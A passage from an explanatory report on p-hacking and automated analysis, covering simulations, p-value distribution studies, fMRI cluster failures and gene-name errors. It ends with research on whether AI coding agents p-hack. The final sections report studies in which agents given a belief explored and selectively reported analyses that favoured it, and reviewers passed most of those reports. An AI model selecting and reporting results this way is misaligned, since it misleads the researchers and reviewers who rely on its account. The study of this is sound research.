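| Add 10 participants per group if the first test fails, then test again | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender or not, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or the trend across all three | 12.6% |
| The first two freedoms together | 14.4% |
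| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

The first row involves three tests, which would have given a false-positive rate of 14% if they had been independent. The last row is alarming because most psychologists in 2011 would not have seen any of the four freedoms as misconduct. A stricter threshold would help but not solve the problem, since 21.5% of the simulated experiments with all four freedoms still reached a p-value below 0.01.

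Simmons and his colleagues also did it with real people. They had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, then asked for their dates of birth and fathers' ages. After adjusting for father's age, they found that the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. The test was standard and the write-up contained nothing untrue, but it left out the choices that had led to the result.

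Adding participants after a failed test is a mild form of optional stopping, which means testing the data as they come in and stopping once the result is significant. This favors significant results, though many researchers think it is harmless because more data is normally a good thing. If our psychologist gets a p-value of 0.30, she carries on, but if she gets 0.04, she stops, even though the next few students might have pushed it back up to 0.09.

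In another simulation by Simmons and colleagues, the researcher started with 10 participants per group and tested again after adding each participant per group, stopping at a significant result or at 50 per group. This produced a false positive 22% of the time. Up to 41 tests were possible, and 41 independent tests would have produced at least one false positive 88% of the time. The actual rate was lower because each test reused nearly all the data from the one before. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted that they had looked at interim results before deciding when to stop collecting data.

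At these rates, a psychologist who analyses each experiment once and leaves the failures unpublished needs 20 experiments, on average, to get a significant result from a drill that does nothing. With all four freedoms she needs fewer than two. Twenty experiments on students could take years, so p-hacking is much faster for her. But an AI agent could write 500 new prompts and rerun the whole honesty experiment in an evening, so running many experiments and reporting the best one would also be quick.

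### How much labour did software save the p-hacker?

A psychologist could do most of this without a computer, and a motivated one in 1955 could have used all four freedoms within a working day. To test as the data came in, she could keep running totals of each group's scores and their squares, and each new test would take a few minutes on a desk calculator. Testing a second outcome would double the arithmetic, which is tedious but manageable.

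Software made more difference when there were dozens of options. Simmons and colleagues reviewed how researchers treated unusually fast or slow reaction times in about 30 articles. They listed six rules for "too fast", from under 100 milliseconds to the fastest 2.5% of responses, and twelve for "too slow", from over 1,000 milliseconds to over 5,000. Each rule is defensible. Together they allow 72 combinations, each of which requires recalculating the averages and the scatter. Few people would do that 72 times by hand, but a short program can do it in seconds.

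The saving was largest for regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several variables at once. A regression with ten variables requires solving at least ten equations together, and changing the list of variables requires redoing much of the work. An economist with a calculator therefore had good reason to choose variables carefully, though some still searched through different equations. In 1940, according to VoxEU, Milton Friedman criticised Jan Tinbergen for selecting equations "because they yield high coefficients of correlation".

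Programs for stepwise regression automated the search. The user supplies a list of candidate variables. The simplest version of the program adds the one most closely related to the outcome, then the one that most improves the fit, and so on until no remaining variable passes a significance test. If there are 20 candidates, all unrelated to the outcome and to one another, and the program admits variables at the 5% level, the chance that it admits at least one is 64%, the same figure as in Selvin's example. The printout then gives that variable a p-value calculated as if the user had chosen it in advance.

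In 1966, two years before SPSS, Selvin and the statistician Alan Stuart noted that many regression programs already screened variables in this way. They classed it as an elaborate form of "fishing", and warned that researchers could not validly apply the standard tests to the surviving variables as though the screening had not happened. They accepted that researchers could sometimes look at their data first, pointing out that survey researchers can rarely state a precise hypothesis before seeing any data.

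The economist Michael Lovell wrote in 1983 that stepwise programs had "partially automated" the art of fishing. Spanos (2000), in *Revisiting data mining*, quotes Lovell's doubt that cheaper searching had brought a matching increase in knowledge of how the economy works. According to an econometrics textbook that Spanos also quotes, the search process "went largely unreported, for it smacked of data mining", and nobody could work out correct p-values for the final equation anyway.

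Researchers kept using stepwise selection despite these warnings. In three leading ecology and behaviour journals, 57% of the 2004 papers that reported multiple regressions used it. Stepwise selection is the clearest way in which software could have increased p-hacking. A user can get a selected result without intending to select one, just by choosing a procedure from a menu.

Still, searching through data isn't always a mistake. Spanos, following Mayo, judges a search by how likely it was to produce such a good result if the claim were false. In 1919 astronomers photographed an eclipse to test Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight. One set of photographs proved useless because the sun's heat had distorted the telescope's mirror. The astronomers got this explanation from the same photographs they used to support it, but their conclusion was sound because they had reliable ways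 of telling a distorted mirror from other problems.

Automation can also improve a search. *Data Mining Reconsidered* used simulations to test a program that started from a large model and simplified it according to a set of rules. The program clearly did better than the search methods Lovell had examined, though it had its own pitfalls. Cheap computation therefore made careless searches easier and some careful ones possible, and we can't tell from the arithmetic which kind scientists mostly ran.

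### Did p-values just below 0.05 become more common?

P-hacking may leave a trace in published p-values. If there is no real effect, every p-value is equally likely, so a valid test gives as many results between 0.040 and 0.045 as between 0.045 and 0.050. If there is a real effect, small p-values are more common than large ones. In a mixture of the two cases, p-values should become steadily less common as they get larger. A bump just below 0.05 needs another explanation, such as researchers who kept trying until they got under the threshold and then stopped.

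*A peculiar prevalence of p values just below .05* (Masicampo and Lalande, 2012) examined 3,627 p-values between 0.01 and 0.10 from three leading psychology journals. It found far more between 0.045 and 0.050 than expected from the rest of the distribution (described in Jarrett, 2012, *Made it!*). An assistant who didn't know the study's purpose got the same result for one of the journals. Because the p-values came from only about a year of issues, they can't show a trend.

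Leggett, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *The life of p*, therefore compared 3,701 p-values from two psychology journals in 1965 and 2005. They found too many near 0.05 in both years, but a much larger excess in 2005. De Winter and Dodou (2015), in *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*, used Leggett's figures to calculate the change in one of the journals, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. In 1965 there were 28 p-values in a narrow band ending at 0.05 and 20 in the next band down, a ratio of 1.40. In 2005 there were 108 and 33, a ratio of 3.27. Across Leggett's whole study, the share of "0.05" values that researchers had wrongly rounded down from a larger value rose from 19% to 42%.

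Leggett and colleagues suggested that modern software and greater pressure to publish might be responsible. With instant calculations, researchers can monitor their results while still collecting data, and can easily drop outliers or add control variables afterwards. This is plausible, but the study compared two years, four decades apart, rather than researchers who used software with researchers who didn't.

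The counts are small, but a standard test on the four of them gives a p-value of about 0.015, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A bigger problem is that both journals had a spike but it had grown in only one of them, as Daniele Fanelli, who studies bias in research, pointed out in Retraction Watch's *“Just significant” results have been around for decades in psychology*. Fanelli thought the authors had a good point about software. But software reached the readers and writers of both journals, so it can't be the whole explanation.

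Computing power is also an unlikely cause of the rounding, since anybody can write 0.054 as 0.05. Software may have contributed a little by giving researchers an exact p-value to round. A psychologist using a printed table in 1965 could see only that her result had missed the 5% threshold.

De Winter and Dodou then searched a much larger set, the abstracts of more than 30 million papers published between 1990 and 2013, and calculated how the share containing various expressions had changed.

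| Expression in the abstract | Growth in its share of abstracts, 1990 to 2013 |
|---|---|
| A p-value from 0.041 to 0.049 | 10.3-fold |
| A p-value from 0.051 to 0.059 | 3.6-fold |
| "p < 0.05" | 1.4-fold |
| "p > 0.05" | 4.8-fold |
| "significant difference" | 1.5-fold |
| "no significant difference" | 1.1-fold |
| "our aim" | 8.3-fold |
| "paradigm shift" | 15.2-fold |

The first two rows suggest that p-hacking grew. The next two suggest the opposite, because reports of "p > 0.05" grew faster than reports of "p < 0.05". The phrase "paradigm shift" grew faster than all of them, presumably for reasons unrelated to statistics software. Abstracts were changing in many ways at once. More journals wanted a structured summary with numbers, and authors increasingly gave exact p-values instead of the thresholds they had once looked up in tables.

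Even after the growth, p-values from 0.041 to 0.049 appeared in only 0.3% of abstracts, and de Winter and Dodou found no bump there, as smaller p-values were still more common. They concluded that the pattern "suggests (but does not prove)" an increase in questionable practices, and listed several harmless explanations. Their study covers the two decades from 1990. By 1990 SPSS was more than 20 years old and already ran on personal computers, so the study misses the period when analyses first became far easier to run.

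### The replies

Lakens (2015) argued in *On the challenges of drawing conclusions from p-values just below 0.05* that even the cautious conclusion went too far. He split the years into three periods and compared how common p-values were in neighbouring ranges. If researchers were increasingly pushing their results just under 0.05, p-values from 0.041 to 0.049 should have become more common relative to those in the range below. They barely did. P-values in the lower range were 1.13 times as common as those in the upper range in the first period, 1.09 times in the second and 1.11 times in the third.

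The larger change was above the 0.05 threshold. P-values from 0.051 to 0.059 were at first 2.27 times as common as those from 0.061 to 0.069, but this ratio fell to 1.79. Lakens suggested that journals and authors had become less willing to count a near miss as support for a hypothesis. If so, near misses were becoming rarer in abstracts, which would make results just below 0.05 appear to surge by comparison.

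Between 1990 and 2013, the number of p-values just below 0.05 also grew faster than the number of very small ones. Lakens explained this by a fall in power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. Less powerful studies produce fewer very small p-values. He assumed that average power fell from 55% to 42% and that p-values in general became ten times as common in abstracts, which would mean 6.7-fold growth for p-values below 0.01 and 9.7-fold growth for those just under 0.05. The observed figures, based on a slightly different count from de Winter and Dodou's, were 6.2 and 11.3.

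The model underestimates the growth in p-values just under 0.05, where p-hacking would show up. This is only weak support for the original claim, because there were just 178 such p-values in 1990, which makes the starting point unreliable. If the comparison starts in 1993 or 1998 instead, that range grew slightly less than the one below it. However, Lakens chose the two power levels because they fitted the data, and he didn't measure the power of any studies. He showed that the data can be explained without an increase in p-hacking, but he didn't establish that power fell.

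Even if he were right, it would not be good news. A short dialogue in Not Stats Chat's *Science and statistical inference* (2015) mocks the relief readers might feel on learning that studies had become weaker and publication bias had grown, but questionable practices had not surged.

*Distributions of p-values smaller than .05 in psychology* (Hartgerink, van Aert and colleagues, 2016) had better data for psychology. A program extracted 258,050 test results from the full text of articles in eight journals, going back to 1985 in most cases. Psychologists usually print the test statistic and sample information next to the p-value, so the program could recalculate the p-value and compare it with the printed one.

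Among exactly reported p-values, Hartgerink and colleagues found a bump just below 0.05 in three of the eight journals, including the one where Leggett had found growth. The bump did not increase over the years, and it vanished when they used the recalculated values, so it came mainly from how psychologists reported their p-values rather than how they analysed their data. They cite earlier counts, by their co-author Michèle Nuijten and others, showing that about 10–15% of psychology papers contain a reporting error that changes whether a result is significant. Computers helped find these errors, because nobody would have rechecked a quarter of a million tests by hand.

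This is the strongest evidence against a growing bump, but not strong evidence against growing p-hacking, because much p-hacking leaves no bump. A researcher who tries several outcomes and reports the smallest p-value will often report one well below 0.05. In simulations by Hartgerink and colleagues, optional stopping left a bump when the true effect was small or absent, but not when it was moderately large. They tried to detect these less visible distortions by modelling the whole curve. One of their two measures pointed to questionable practices, but they concluded that it was hard to generalize from such models.

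More recent results from psychology are encouraging. In the early 2010s, psychologists began to find that many published effects did not reappear when other teams repeated the experiments. They call this period the replication crisis. In *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (2025), Bogdan examined p-values from 240,355 psychology articles published between 2004 and 2024 and found that the typical study came to report markedly stronger p-values in every branch of the field.

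Weak p-values became rarer over those 20 years even though computing got much cheaper, so cheap computation doesn't inevitably fill journals with barely significant results. Psychologists were also paying far more attention to sample sizes and flexible analysis during this period, which fits the view that a field's standards matter more than the price of a calculation. The decline isn't proof of less p-hacking, however, because a researcher who picks the best of many analyses can also produce a strong p-value.

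### Separating software from everything else

None of these studies isolates the effect of software, because trends in published p-values also reflect other changes. Between 1965 and 2005, psychologists got computers, but they also faced more pressure to publish and changed how they reported results. The American Psychological Association's style guide called for p-values to two decimal places until 2010 and three afterwards, and that change alone is enough to move thousands of values from one side of a narrow band to the other.

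The size of the effect probably varied by field. Software removed the most labour from regressions on survey and economic data, where researchers very likely tried more specifications than before and didn't report them all. The effect was probably smaller in simple experiments. Psychology journals were already full of significant results in 1959, when testing a second outcome took a few more minutes on a calculator. Leggett and Hartgerink both studied psychology journals, so their results are a poor guide to the fields where software saved the most labour.

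Historians could still get closer to an answer, because universities acquired SPSS and its competitors in different years. They could find out when each campus got a package, then compare its researchers' articles from before and after that date with articles from campuses that did not yet have one. Pressure to publish and journal style would have affected both groups. The comparison should cover the number of tests and control variables as well as the p-values, because a bump in the p-values is an unreliable sign of p-hacking. Richer universities probably got packages first, which would complicate the comparison, and unpublished analyses would remain invisible.

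An experiment would avoid both problems. It could give several hundred analysts the same dataset, built so that the treatment has no effect. Half of them, chosen at random, would be allowed one run a day, as at Surrey in 1974, and the rest as many as they liked. A log would record every analysis, including those the analysts never mentioned. Within each half, some would earn a bonus for a significant result and others for a correct one. If unlimited runs produced more false findings only among analysts with a bonus for significance, easy computation would be dangerous mainly to people who already wanted a particular answer. If false findings rose in both bonus groups, convenience alone would be enough to produce them.

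## When does a fixed procedure beat expert judgement, and when does it spread one error everywhere?

A fixed procedure usually does at least as well as experts if people have checked it against cases with known answers and if it requires stronger evidence as the number of tries increases. Simple formulas have matched or beaten clinicians in nearly every comparison since the 1920s, and geneticists got far more reliable results after they stopped relying on hunches about which genes mattered. But a procedure that nobody has checked properly can put the same mistake into thousands of papers, as happened with a standard brain-imaging test and with spreadsheets that turn gene names into dates.

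### Formulas against clinicians

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Burgess of 3,000 released offenders. For each offender, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of previous offences, pointed towards success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe this as the earliest comparison of a fixed procedure with expert judgement that they know of.

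Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, collected about 20 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In every study, the formula did as well as the experts or better. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students. They had test scores, personality inventories, an eight-page form and an interview, while the formula used only an aptitude score and the student's high-school record. The formula did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. In a 1941 study, psychiatrists predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Of the patients who went into remission, a 30-item scale correctly identified about 90% and the psychiatrists about 52%.

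Grove and four colleagues later did a much larger meta-analysis, published in full in 2000, covering 136 studies of predictions about health or behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used, and more. Their experience made little difference. Grove and Meehl found nothing that the eight exceptions had in common, and attributed them to chance and the clinicians' extra information.

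Ties between experts and fixed procedures are still common. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* reports that a machine-learning model correctly predicted whether patients would stop harming themselves in 67% of cases and their therapists in 63%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The therapists' confidence had no detectable relation to their accuracy.

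All of this concerns one narrow task, combining known facts into a prediction about a person. People still chose the facts, and in the electroshock study many of the 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions. Grove and Meehl did not suggest that a formula could replace a scientist who is looking for ideas. The researchers could also check the predictions against what later happened, such as whether a parolee reoffended.

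Someone who weighs a dozen test results to decide whether an AI model is safe is making a judgement similar to the clinicians', and is probably no more consistent. A formula might well help, but it would be harder to test than Burgess's count. He had 3,000 parolees with known outcomes, and there is no comparable set of advanced AI models known to have been safe or dangerous.

### The search for depression genes

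Geneticists who studied depression used to begin with a hunch about which gene mattered. For instance, many antidepressants act on serotonin, so the gene for the protein that clears serotonin from nerve cells looked like a good candidate. A team would compare how often a variant of the gene occurred in people with and without depression, and test the difference at the 5% significance level.

*The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013, a search for genetic association studies of depression returned more than 1,500 articles. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, and few groups agreed with one another. Even if none of those genes mattered, testing each one once would have produced about ten significant results, and many teams had tested the same genes repeatedly.

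Pooling the studies did not settle the matter. Of 26 genes with a meta-analysis, seven had a significant result, when chance alone would give one or two. But a meta-analysis can pool only the results that researchers report, so any selection in those results carries over to the pooled estimate. Five meta-analyses of the same variant of the serotonin gene gave p-values of 0.007, 0.049, "below 0.05", 0.198 and 0.28. None of them found that the variant raised the odds of depression by more than about 20%.

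Genome-wide scans test hundreds of thousands or more common variants in each person's DNA, so researchers no longer choose which variants to test on a hunch. Common variants amount to roughly a million independent tests, so a 5% threshold would produce about 50,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore divided 0.05 by a million and adopted a fixed threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which keeps the chance of even one false positive in the whole scan at about 5%. They also came to expect a team to find the same variant again in a second, independent group of people.

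Under this standard, a difference has to be about 5.5 times its standard error instead of 2, so a study needs nearly eight times as many people to detect the same effect. *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression* reports that the early genome scans did not clearly identify any variants for depression. That was the right answer for samples of that size. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* reports that larger scans have since found dozens to hundreds of relevant places in the genome, each with a very small effect.

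Geneticists chose candidate genes for depression on biologically reasonable hunches and spent decades studying them. In 2019 Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most studied ones against several measures of depression and found little evidence that the usual variants of any of them were related to it. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* reports this result in its argument against the candidate-gene approach.

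The threshold was only partly responsible for the scans' more reliable results, because the scans also had far more participants. A candidate-gene study of 100,000 people would have given a sound answer too. The threshold made it obvious that small studies were useless, which gave research groups a reason to pool their data. Researchers still have to use judgement to decide who counts as depressed. They also have to check whether the depressed and healthy groups differ in ancestry and correct for it if they do. Otherwise, a scan at any threshold will also pick out variants that merely reflect ancestry.

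### Brain scans of people doing nothing

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The software divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and tests each one, so brain researchers have the same multiple-testing problem as geneticists. A common solution is to look for clusters of neighbouring voxels. The program first keeps every voxel with a p-value below some cut-off, usually 0.01 or 0.001. It then calculates how large a cluster could arise by chance, and reports only larger ones. If it does this correctly, only 5% of studies with no real effect will report any cluster at all.

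The size limit depends on how similar the noise is in nearby voxels. The three most popular packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, all modelled the correlation between two voxels at distance r as a bell-shaped curve, exp(−r²/2b²), where b sets the width. If b is 5 mm, voxels 15 mm apart have a correlation of only about 1%. In real scans the correlation falls off much more slowly at long distances, so noise alone produces bigger clumps than the curve predicts.

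Developers had mostly tested such methods on simulated data, because scanning people is expensive. But simulations that assume noise follows a bell-shaped curve can't show that real noise departs from it. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, used real scans instead. They took public data from 499 healthy people who had lain in a scanner without a task, and analysed it as if these people had been performing one at set times. In a typical run, they drew 20 people at random, split them into two groups of ten and used a software package to look for differences in brain activity between the groups. There was no real difference to find, so any significant cluster was a false positive. They ran a thousand such analyses for each combination of settings, about 3 million in all.

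The three researchers compared the packages against a permutation test, which swaps people between the two groups thousands of times and records how large the biggest clumps are. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the noise. The table also includes a popular rule of thumb, which they had tested in an earlier version of the study, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015).

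| Method | Analyses with at least one false cluster (target: 5%) |
|---|---|
| Standard cluster test, cut-off 0.01 | Mostly 15–40%, at worst 70% |
| Standard cluster test, cut-off 0.001 | Mostly 5–15% |
| Rule of thumb: cut-off 0.001, then any clump of at least 80 mm³ (10 small voxels) | 50–90% with nearly all methods |
| Permutation test | About 5% when comparing two groups, at worst 40% with a single group |

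A researcher's risk depended heavily on which package they used. The default cut-off was 0.001 in SPM and 0.01 in FSL. In a sample of 480 published studies, 69% of those using SPM and 65% of those using FSL had the default cut-off. The difference between the two groups probably came from the defaults rather than the researchers' own judgement.

The false clusters also tended to appear in the same places, especially the posterior cingulate, a region near the back of the brain's midline. Two laboratories could therefore find the same false effect and reasonably believe they had confirmed each other's results.

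The rule of thumb did worst, and its history is a good example of ritual. Its inventors calibrated it on one group of 32 people, with voxels large enough that ten filled about 610 mm³. Later software often resampled images into voxels so small that ten fill only 80 mm³. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* found 152 papers that still cited the original article to justify their threshold. Only 30 used the values it recommended, and none of those matched both the voxel size and the smoothing it had assumed.

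### The correction and the developers' replies

*Cluster failure* originally stated that its results called into question "some 40,000 fMRI studies", which was roughly the number of fMRI papers in existence. Newspapers reported that a software bug might have invalidated 15 years of research. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols called 40,000 the one number he regretted, and roughly estimated that 3,500 papers had used the standard test with the 0.01 cut-off. A later estimate was 2,500 papers out of 23,000. The journal at first declined to print a correction, on the grounds that it concerned interpretation and not fact, then changed its mind.

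Nichols also estimated that 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple tests. Their results were probably less reliable than those produced with the faulty procedure.

The developers of AFNI disputed the tone more than the substance. In *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*, Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017) objected that the famous 70% error rate was the worst result from over 3,000 sets of simulations and didn't come from AFNI. AFNI did have a bug that had gone unnoticed for 15 years, but they reran the analyses with and without it and found that it added at most about 5 percentage points to the error rate. They accepted that the bell-shaped curve was wrong, which mattered more at the 0.01 cut-off, so they replaced it with a longer-tailed one and added a permutation test.

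Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, defended SPM. They wrote that the theory behind the cluster test holds only for strict cut-offs, so its failure at 0.01 was "well known", and SPM's usual 0.001 was sound. They also argued that using the same pretend task for everyone was a mistake, because real fluctuations in the scans might line up with it. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, therefore gave each person a different random task schedule, and the error rates stayed high. However, they found that signals from large veins had caused some of the false positives in single groups, even with the permutation test.

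Flandin and Friston were largely right about the 0.001 cut-off. Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada (2017) rechecked real task data with a permutation method and found that nearly all clusters reported at that cut-off held up. At 0.01, only clusters with p-values below 0.00001 consistently did. But "well known" must have meant well known to specialists, since thousands of papers had used the looser cut-off. Flandin and Friston noted that new researchers enter the field without knowing these foundations. Brown and Behrmann, in *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, similarly complained that some of the programs are so easy to use that they hide how complicated the methods are.

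### Genes that turn into dates

Excel converts anything that looks like a date into a date. If a biologist opens a list of genes that includes *MARCH1*, Excel changes that name to 1 March. It does the same to *MARC1*, a different gene, so nobody can tell from the converted entry alone which gene it was.

For *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Ziemann and colleagues wrote a program to search the Excel files attached to papers published in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained gene name errors. The rate was above 20% in *Nature* and *Nature Genetics*, perhaps because their papers come with larger datasets. *BMC Bioinformatics*, one of the 18 journals, had published the original warning about the problem.

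The 2016 count attracted a lot of attention, but a follow-up, *Gene name errors* (2021), found that the error rate did not change substantially between 2014 and 2020. Its figure of 30.9% was about half again as high as the 2016 figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the recount covered a wider range of journals and also caught dates that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers. In June 2022, *Gene Updater* still found date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene names.

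Most of these errors probably did little damage, since a list of several hundred genes is still useful with two missing. Their persistence is more worrying. Excel shows no warning, reviewers rarely open the attached files, and the biologist who made the list has no reason to look for a mistake that a human would never make. Comparing two lists would expose typing errors, because people misspell different genes, but it can miss Excel's errors because Excel damages the same few genes every time.

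### Four questions to ask of an automated method

The big advantage of a shared tool over thousands of separate judgements is that someone can test and repair it for everyone at once. Three researchers with public data checked the cluster test for the whole of brain imaging, and nobody could have done that for the private hunches of a thousand geneticists. A default can also spread a repair. *Trends in the sample size, statistics, and contributions to the BrainMap database* reports that the developers of GingerALE, a program for combining brain-imaging studies, fixed several errors in 2016 and made a better method the default. That method has been the most popular one since, although an influential paper and a later guideline had also recommended it.

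The successes and failures above suggest four questions for any automated method, whether it is a formula, a statistics package or an AI agent:

1. Has anyone tried it on cases where they knew the right answer? The cases have to resemble real use. One of FSL's methods had very few false positives on resting scans, but when Eklund and colleagues compared groups of people who had all done the same real task, it was no better than FSL's ordinary method.
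2. Does the standard of evidence rise with the number of tries? The count has to include the attempts that nobody reported.
3. Can someone check the result on independent data? A second team that uses the same faulty tool may only repeat the error.
4. Is someone still examining the tool, and will users hear about what they find? SPM's developers knew when the cluster test failed, but many of the people who ran it evidently didn't.

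In the honesty experiment, the team could answer the first question by running the test on a chatbot trained to contradict everything. Answering the second requires little more than a complete log of what the agents ran. The third is harder, because fresh prompts written by the same agent may miss the same problems as the old ones. The first question is also hard for some of the most important properties, such as whether a model is scheming, because the only models with known answers are those researchers have deliberately made to misbehave.

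## Do AI agents p-hack when they analyse data?

AI agents can p-hack, and some do it readily when told to look for support for a hypothesis. The effect of only giving an agent a belief is less clear. Three studies from 2026 found that it made little difference, while a fourth found that agents with opposing beliefs drew opposing conclusions from the same data. Much of the disagreement between the studies probably comes from differences in how long the agents searched and what they had to report at the end.

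Agents are the nearest successor to the statistics package. SPSS ran whichever test the user picked from its menu, but an agent picks the test itself, along with the variables, the exclusions and the wording of the conclusion. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 social scientists, 81% had tried AI chatbots in their research and 20% had adopted coding agents. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) describes 651 papers that agents at the Social Catalyst Lab wrote without human guidance, each estimating the effect of a programme from real data.

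Agents are also much easier to study than people. A psychologist who tries six analyses and reports one rarely writes down the other five, but a program can log everything an agent runs. A researcher can give the same data to hundreds of copies of an agent, change one paragraph of the instructions for some of them, and compare the results.

### When people analyse the same data

Before AI agents were tested this way, researchers ran many-analyst studies with people, in which independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same dataset. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues as a landmark example. They asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Since every team had the same data,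 the disagreement came from how they analysed it.

A later project asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. George Borjas and Nate Breznau then found that the results were related to what the researchers had believed beforehand.

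Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, measured this for 42 of the teams. They classed teams that strongly believed the hypothesis as anti-immigration and teams that doubted it as pro-immigration. Each team had estimated the change in support for welfare when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The two groups' average estimates differed by 2.8 percentage points.

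The human results can't show how that gap arose. The two camps may have tried different analyses, or they may have tried much the same ones and reported different results.

### A hundred analyses and one report

To find out, Miao and colleagues gave opposing beliefs to copies of the same agent and logged everything the copies did. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They tested the immigration question and three others on which scientists have disagreed: whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. Each agent got its belief from a short paragraph in its instructions. The researchers told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell any of them to p-hack or to reach a particular result.

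In each of ten rounds, every agent wrote and ran ten specifications, looked at all its results so far, and decided what to try next. It then picked one of its 100 specifications as its main finding. With 20 agents for each of two beliefs on each of four questions, this produced 160 reports.

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. Over the next nine rounds, their average results drifted apart because they tried different things, which Miao and colleagues call exploration. Selection then widened the gap, since the single results that the agents chose to report were further apart than the tenth-round averages. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially on every question.

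The immigration data show how exploration can bias a result without any one analysis looking odd. An analyst can defensibly measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or as a flow (the net number of people arriving over some period). Specifications that used stocks mostly gave negative results, while those that used flows tended to give positive ones. Agents with pro-immigration instructions had about twice the odds of using a flow measure as agents with anti-immigration instructions.

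The logs also contain the agents' reasons. In one case, two agents ran almost the same simple regression and got almost the same slightly negative result. The anti-immigration agent noted it as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries had probably distorted it, and planned to compare each country only with itself over time. That is a reasonable motive for another analysis, and across all the specifications this adjustment made a negative result more likely. But only the pro-immigration agent looked for a problem. The psychologist with the memory drill did much the same when she asked about the health of two students whose scores weakened her case.

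On the immigration question, the two groups of agents reported estimates 2.0 percentage points apart, which is 72% of the gap between the human camps. The agent groups differed far more than the human camps in how statistically significant their results looked. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error differed by 0.6 on average between the human camps and by 5.7 between the agent groups.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures at random among countries and survey years, so that the figures no longer had any real connection with people's attitudes to welfare. The gap only shrank to 0.8 points, so the agents could reach opposing conclusions about a relationship that did not exist. There was a similar gap when OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, replaced Claude Code. Telling every agent exactly which outcome and which measure of immigration to use did not remove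 the gap either.

The agents could reach very different answers to the same question. Miao and colleagues pooled more than 6,000 specifications for the immigration question, including some from agents with no stated belief, and kept the 4,392 that passed an AI review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. A reader who saw one report and its confidence interval would have badly underestimated the uncertainty.

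An agent took about 15 minutes to run 100 specifications, at a cost of about $1.68, so all 160 reports cost roughly $270. A sociologist at Surrey in 1974, with one run a day, would have needed more than three months to run 100 specifications.

### What the reviewers could see

Reviewers passed most of these reports. Miao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review the work of Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that no model would grade itself, and it passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). They also had people with doctoral-level training in statistics check a sample of 40 for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. Three people read each report, and at least two of the three passed 31 of the 40. The AI reviewer passed reports from opposing camps at similar rates, so neither camp was using obviously worse methods to get its results.

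The reviewers weren't necessarily careless, because a good reviewer should pass most analyses under the conditions they worked in. They saw a summary of the one analysis the agent had chosen, with its variables, sample, controls and model, and nothing about the other 99. They were instructed not to count a different but defensible choice as a mistake. Another AI had also already checked the reports and repaired some of the statistics. Most peer reviewers work under similar conditions, since a published paper rarely lists what its authors tried and dropped.

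*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's intelligence, which is its ability to find the truth, from its integrity, which means that only the evidence shapes its conclusions. The reviewers missed a lack of integrity. A reviewer can check much of an analyst's intelligence from a summary of the methods, but judging its integrity requires knowing why it chose those methods, which the summary leaves out.

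The reviewers did not agree with one another very well either. Individual reviewers passed 69% of the analyses on average. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, fewer than the 31 it would have matched by passing everything. The sample is small, but the result gives little support for replacing human review with AI review.

### When the instructions ask for support

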